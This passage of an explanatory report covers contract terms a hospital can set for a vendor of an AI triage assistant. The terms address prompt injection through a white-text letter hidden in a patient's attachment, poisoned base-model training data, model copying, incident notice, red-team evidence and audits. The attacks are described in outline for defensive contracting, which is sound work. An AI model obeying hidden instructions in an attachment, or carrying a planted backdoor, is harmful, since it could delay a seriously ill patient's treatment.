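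C4 is the most difficult of these terms to negotiate. In June 2026, GSA proposed passing its requirements down the supply chain. PSC (2026), a trade association for government contractors, called the obligations unworkable for developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Such a developer may have no contract with the vendor. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that, in the final version, subcontractors must take on the requirements only if they handle government data. Bruce Andrews of the chipmaker Nvidia had argued for this approach, writing, "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship."

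That principle works less well for poisoning than for confidentiality. The base model's developer may never receive a patient's record, but a backdoor in the model could still delay that patient's treatment. The hospital therefore needs the vendor to disclose what it could not obtain. The vendor might write that it knows only the published description of the base model's training data, and that it will scan each new version and have nurses check a sample of ratings. The hospital can then decide whether to accept the remaining risk.

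### Four conflicts within the contract

The rule that the stricter term prevails cannot settle every conflict. When a lower rate limit conflicts with a higher throughput guarantee, either could count as stricter, because the limit restricts people trying to copy the model and the guarantee demands more of the vendor. The exhibit needs specific answers for four such conflicts.

> D1. The throughput guarantee applies to the Hospital's total traffic. Refusing a message under B1 does not breach the guarantee. During an attack, the Vendor may slow total traffic for up to one hour, and for longer only with the Hospital's consent.

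Bridge and colleagues leave blanks for how many requests per second the vendor must handle, both continuously and in short bursts. If the hospital chose one request per second, the vendor would have to handle 86,400 messages a day, almost 29 times the usual number. With a cap of 20 messages a day per patient account, it would take 4,320 accounts to send that many. The capacity requirement and the cap are therefore compatible on an ordinary day and even during a flu outbreak that triples the traffic. The one-hour exception is for attacks that use many accounts at once.

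> D2. The Vendor may delay a message, block it, or refer it to a nurse, but shall not alter a rating to mislead a suspected copier.

The hospital needs this ban because an accuracy guarantee would probably not catch ratings that the vendor altered on a mistaken suspicion. If the vendor altered one rating in a thousand, measured accuracy might fall from 95% to 94.9%, too small a change to notice. Bridge and colleagues would also measure accuracy on an agreed set of test cases, which would not include messages from suspected accounts. Omitting a confidence score is acceptable under D2 because it does not change the rating.

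> D3. The Vendor may keep messages for 30 days for security monitoring, and flagged messages for 12 months. It shall not use them for anything else. If the Hospital agrees in writing, the Vendor may keep records needed for an open investigation despite a deletion instruction.

The vendor has to keep messages to compare them over time, but deletion terms can be strict. Bridge and colleagues' wording requires the vendor to delete customer data, including caches, logs and embeddings, within 30 days of an instruction. It allows up to 90 more days for backups and exempts data that the law requires the vendor to keep, but neither provision covers a security investigation. D3 would have to amend those terms expressly.

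The vendor could log only each message's time, length, account code and monitoring score. GSA's June draft similarly required audit logs that track processing without capturing government data (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*). Such a log would show that an account had sent 15 long messages overnight, but not whether they contained hidden instructions. It would still be sensitive, because it would show that a particular patient had contacted a triage service 15 times in one night. National Law Review recommends treating data about how people use a model as confidential because it can reveal patterns of behaviour.

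A 30-day limit weakens security, because an attacker who waits five weeks between attempts will look new each time. The hospital should accept that risk, because keeping every patient's messages for a year would expose far more people if someone stole them.

> D4. The Hospital shall not pay for a message that the Vendor blocks. A blocked honest message counts towards the Service's refusal rate.

Charging for blocked requests, as Anthropic does for many of them, would not deter attackers here, because the attackers are patients and the hospital pays the bill. B1 also limits the vendor's cost by allowing each account only 20 messages a day. A vendor that reaches its base model through another company's API may have to pay for blocked requests itself. The hospital could then agree to reimburse the actual cost up to a monthly limit.

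The second sentence of D4 closes a loophole in how refusals are counted. The refusal rate in Bridge and colleagues' service-level exhibit leaves out inputs that break the rules on use. If the vendor decides which inputs those are, it could count every blocked message as an attack and report that it had refused no honest ones, so the nurse who reads the message should decide instead.

### What the vendor must report

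> E1. The Vendor shall telephone the Hospital within two hours of having reason to suspect that an attack or malfunction changed a rating or stopped a message from reaching a nurse.
>
> E2. The Vendor shall notify the Hospital in writing within 24 hours of having reason to suspect that someone has copied the Model, planted training data or used the Model to obtain another person's information.
>
> E3. The Vendor shall report blocked attempts in a monthly summary. If nobody has reviewed an alert after 24 hours, the Vendor has reason to suspect the attack that the alert indicates.

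These clauses match the notice period to what the hospital has to do, which avoids a separate notice for every failed prompt injection. A changed rating may mean a seriously ill patient is waiting too long, so the hospital needs to know in time to help. A copied model is serious, but the hospital can respond the next day. The last sentence of E3 prevents the vendor from avoiding its duty by ignoring its own alerts.

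E1 includes malfunctions because the cause may be unclear at first. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's sample wording also covers "AI model failures, performance anomalies" in addition to security incidents. It allows two hours to report critical incidents and 24 hours to report others. The Council's separate sample for business associate agreements suggests two days for reporting AI-related breaches, which include the theft of a model if it may contain patient data. A hospital that used only that sample might not be told about the theft of a model trained on invented cases.

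### Evidence beyond a SOC 2 report

In a SOC 2 examination, the vendor describes its system and controls, and the auditor tests those controls against general criteria. If the vendor's description covers logins, backups and software updates but not the filter on patients' attachments, the auditor may never test the filter. The report can then be accurate and favourable without giving any evidence on B2. The hospital could ask the vendor to add the Part B controls to its description before the next examination. That examination would show whether the controls operated throughout the period, but not necessarily how well they stopped a skilled attacker.

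A red-team summary can help with that if it gives the date, the model version, who the testers were, what they knew about the defences, how many attempts they made, how many succeeded and which weaknesses remain. "No successful attacks" could mean very little if the testers made few attempts. After ten failed attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level, compared with about 1.5% after 200. Both figures assume that the attempts were independent and typical of real attacks.

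Logs can show whether the vendor operates a control every day. For B1, the hospital can compare the number of refused messages with the vendor's settings. For B2, it can submit a white-text letter to a test copy of the assistant and ask the vendor for the log entry. If there is no entry, either the monitor missed the letter or the log is incomplete. The hospital should not try this on the live service, where the letter could displace a real patient in the queue.

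The vendor may object that audits expose trade secrets. None of the evidence listed for Part B requires the vendor's source code or model weights, which GSA's June draft also let contractors withhold, according to Letson and colleagues. The vendor may also object to fifty hospitals each sending an auditor. Bridge and colleagues mention joint audits as a common compromise, so one team could test the shared system for all the hospitals and then check each hospital's own limits. They would allow one audit a year, plus more after an incident. The hospital should insist on the post-incident audits, because last year's test will not show how a new attack got through.

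### Published clauses from the health sector and the US government

The hospital can use existing clauses for some of the exhibit. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's guide has two sets of sample clauses, one for commercial contracts and one for business associate agreements. GSA's AI contract clause took effect on 19 October 2026, before any formal rulemaking. It applies when the government buys a product in which a language model is a material feature and that model handles government data. The table takes GSA's terms from Will and *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

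| Subject | Health Sector Coordinating Council samples | GSA's final clause |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 2 hours for critical incidents, 24 hours for others | 72 hours for a material violation of the clause |
| Changes to the model | Release notes 30 days before an update; testing before release | Notice within 7 days of a change that materially weakens safety guardrails or truthfulness |
| Suppliers | Same restrictions for those that handle patient data | Same requirements for AI subcontractors that handle government data |
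| Testing | Security test results from the vendor, including resistance to adversarial attack | Government's own automated assessments, including for safety |
| Stopping use | Isolation of affected systems after an incident until the customer is satisfied | Suspension at any time |

Like the exhibits that cause the original problem, the council's commercial security clause names no attack on a model. It requires encryption, multi-factor authentication, audit logs, annual penetration testing and a framework such as HITRUST or SOC 2. The sample business associate terms name adversarial attacks, model inversion and membership inference, but only where they could expose patient data. A hospital that used both sets of terms would have a weak claim over the white-text letter, because the letter exposes no patient's record. Neither set requires rate limits or checks for poisoned training data. The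 council's terms on testing are stronger, because they require the vendor to update its test results with each version of the model.

GSA's most useful idea for the hospital is the right to suspend the model at any time. The June draft would have allowed suspension only until the contractor had satisfactorily addressed a performance problem. With a similar right, the hospital could suspend the model without first proving a breach and have nurses sort messages while the vendor investigates. The government also reserves the right to run its own tests, and Letson and colleagues report that under the June draft it would not have had to disclose them. Secret tests stop a vendor from preparing for particular questions, but they make it harder for the vendor to dispute a bad result. The hospital could keep its test letters secret beforehand and show them to the vendor afterwards.

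Even a buyer as large as the US government had to compromise. After comments from industry, GSA settled for "reasonable efforts" to make models answer factually. It also capped a contractor's liability for decommissioning costs after termination for cause at 25% of the affected order. A single hospital has much less bargaining power and should expect the vendor to reject parts of its draft.

### A likely counter-draft

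Put together, the vendor positions that Bridge and colleagues predict suggest a reply along these lines:

> The Vendor will use commercially reasonable efforts to protect the Service against AI-specific threats, consistent with its SOC 2 report and its security policies, which it may update. It will notify the Customer within 72 hours of confirming a Security Event. It may limit, filter or modify use of the Service to protect its systems. Service credits are the Customer's sole remedy.

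"Commercially reasonable efforts" is as vague as "industry standards", even though this wording sounds cooperative and mentions AI. The vendor may also update its policies, so it could weaken a control without breaking the contract.

The notice term no longer covers AI security incidents, so the vendor might not have to report the white-text letter, a poisoned base model or a copied assistant. For incidents the vendor must report, the notice period starts only once the incident is confirmed.

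The phrase "limit, filter or modify" is the most dangerous one for patients, although it looks routine. It would let the vendor slow the whole hospital's traffic during a flu outbreak, or alter ratings for accounts it suspected of copying the model.

The final sentence would leave the hospital with very little money. Bridge and colleagues' service credits range from 10% to 50% of the monthly fee, or $1,000 to $5,000 on a fee of $10,000. They apply only when the service is unavailable, so a poisoned assistant that ran without interruption would earn the hospital no credit. Bridge and colleagues therefore state that credits are not the customer's only remedy.

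As concessions, the hospital could accept one round of prompt injection testing a year instead of two, a tester shared with other hospitals, and summaries instead of full logs. If the model was not trained on its records, the hospital could also accept a commitment to reasonable efforts to prevent extraction.

The hospital should insist on the inspection of attachments, the two-hour telephone call, the ban on altered ratings and the disclosure about the base model. These protect patients directly, and none requires the vendor to guarantee that an attack will fail. If the vendor will not inspect attachments, the hospital can switch them off and ask patients to type their symptoms. That would stop the white-text letter, but nurses would also lose genuine doctors' letters that might show how ill a patient is.
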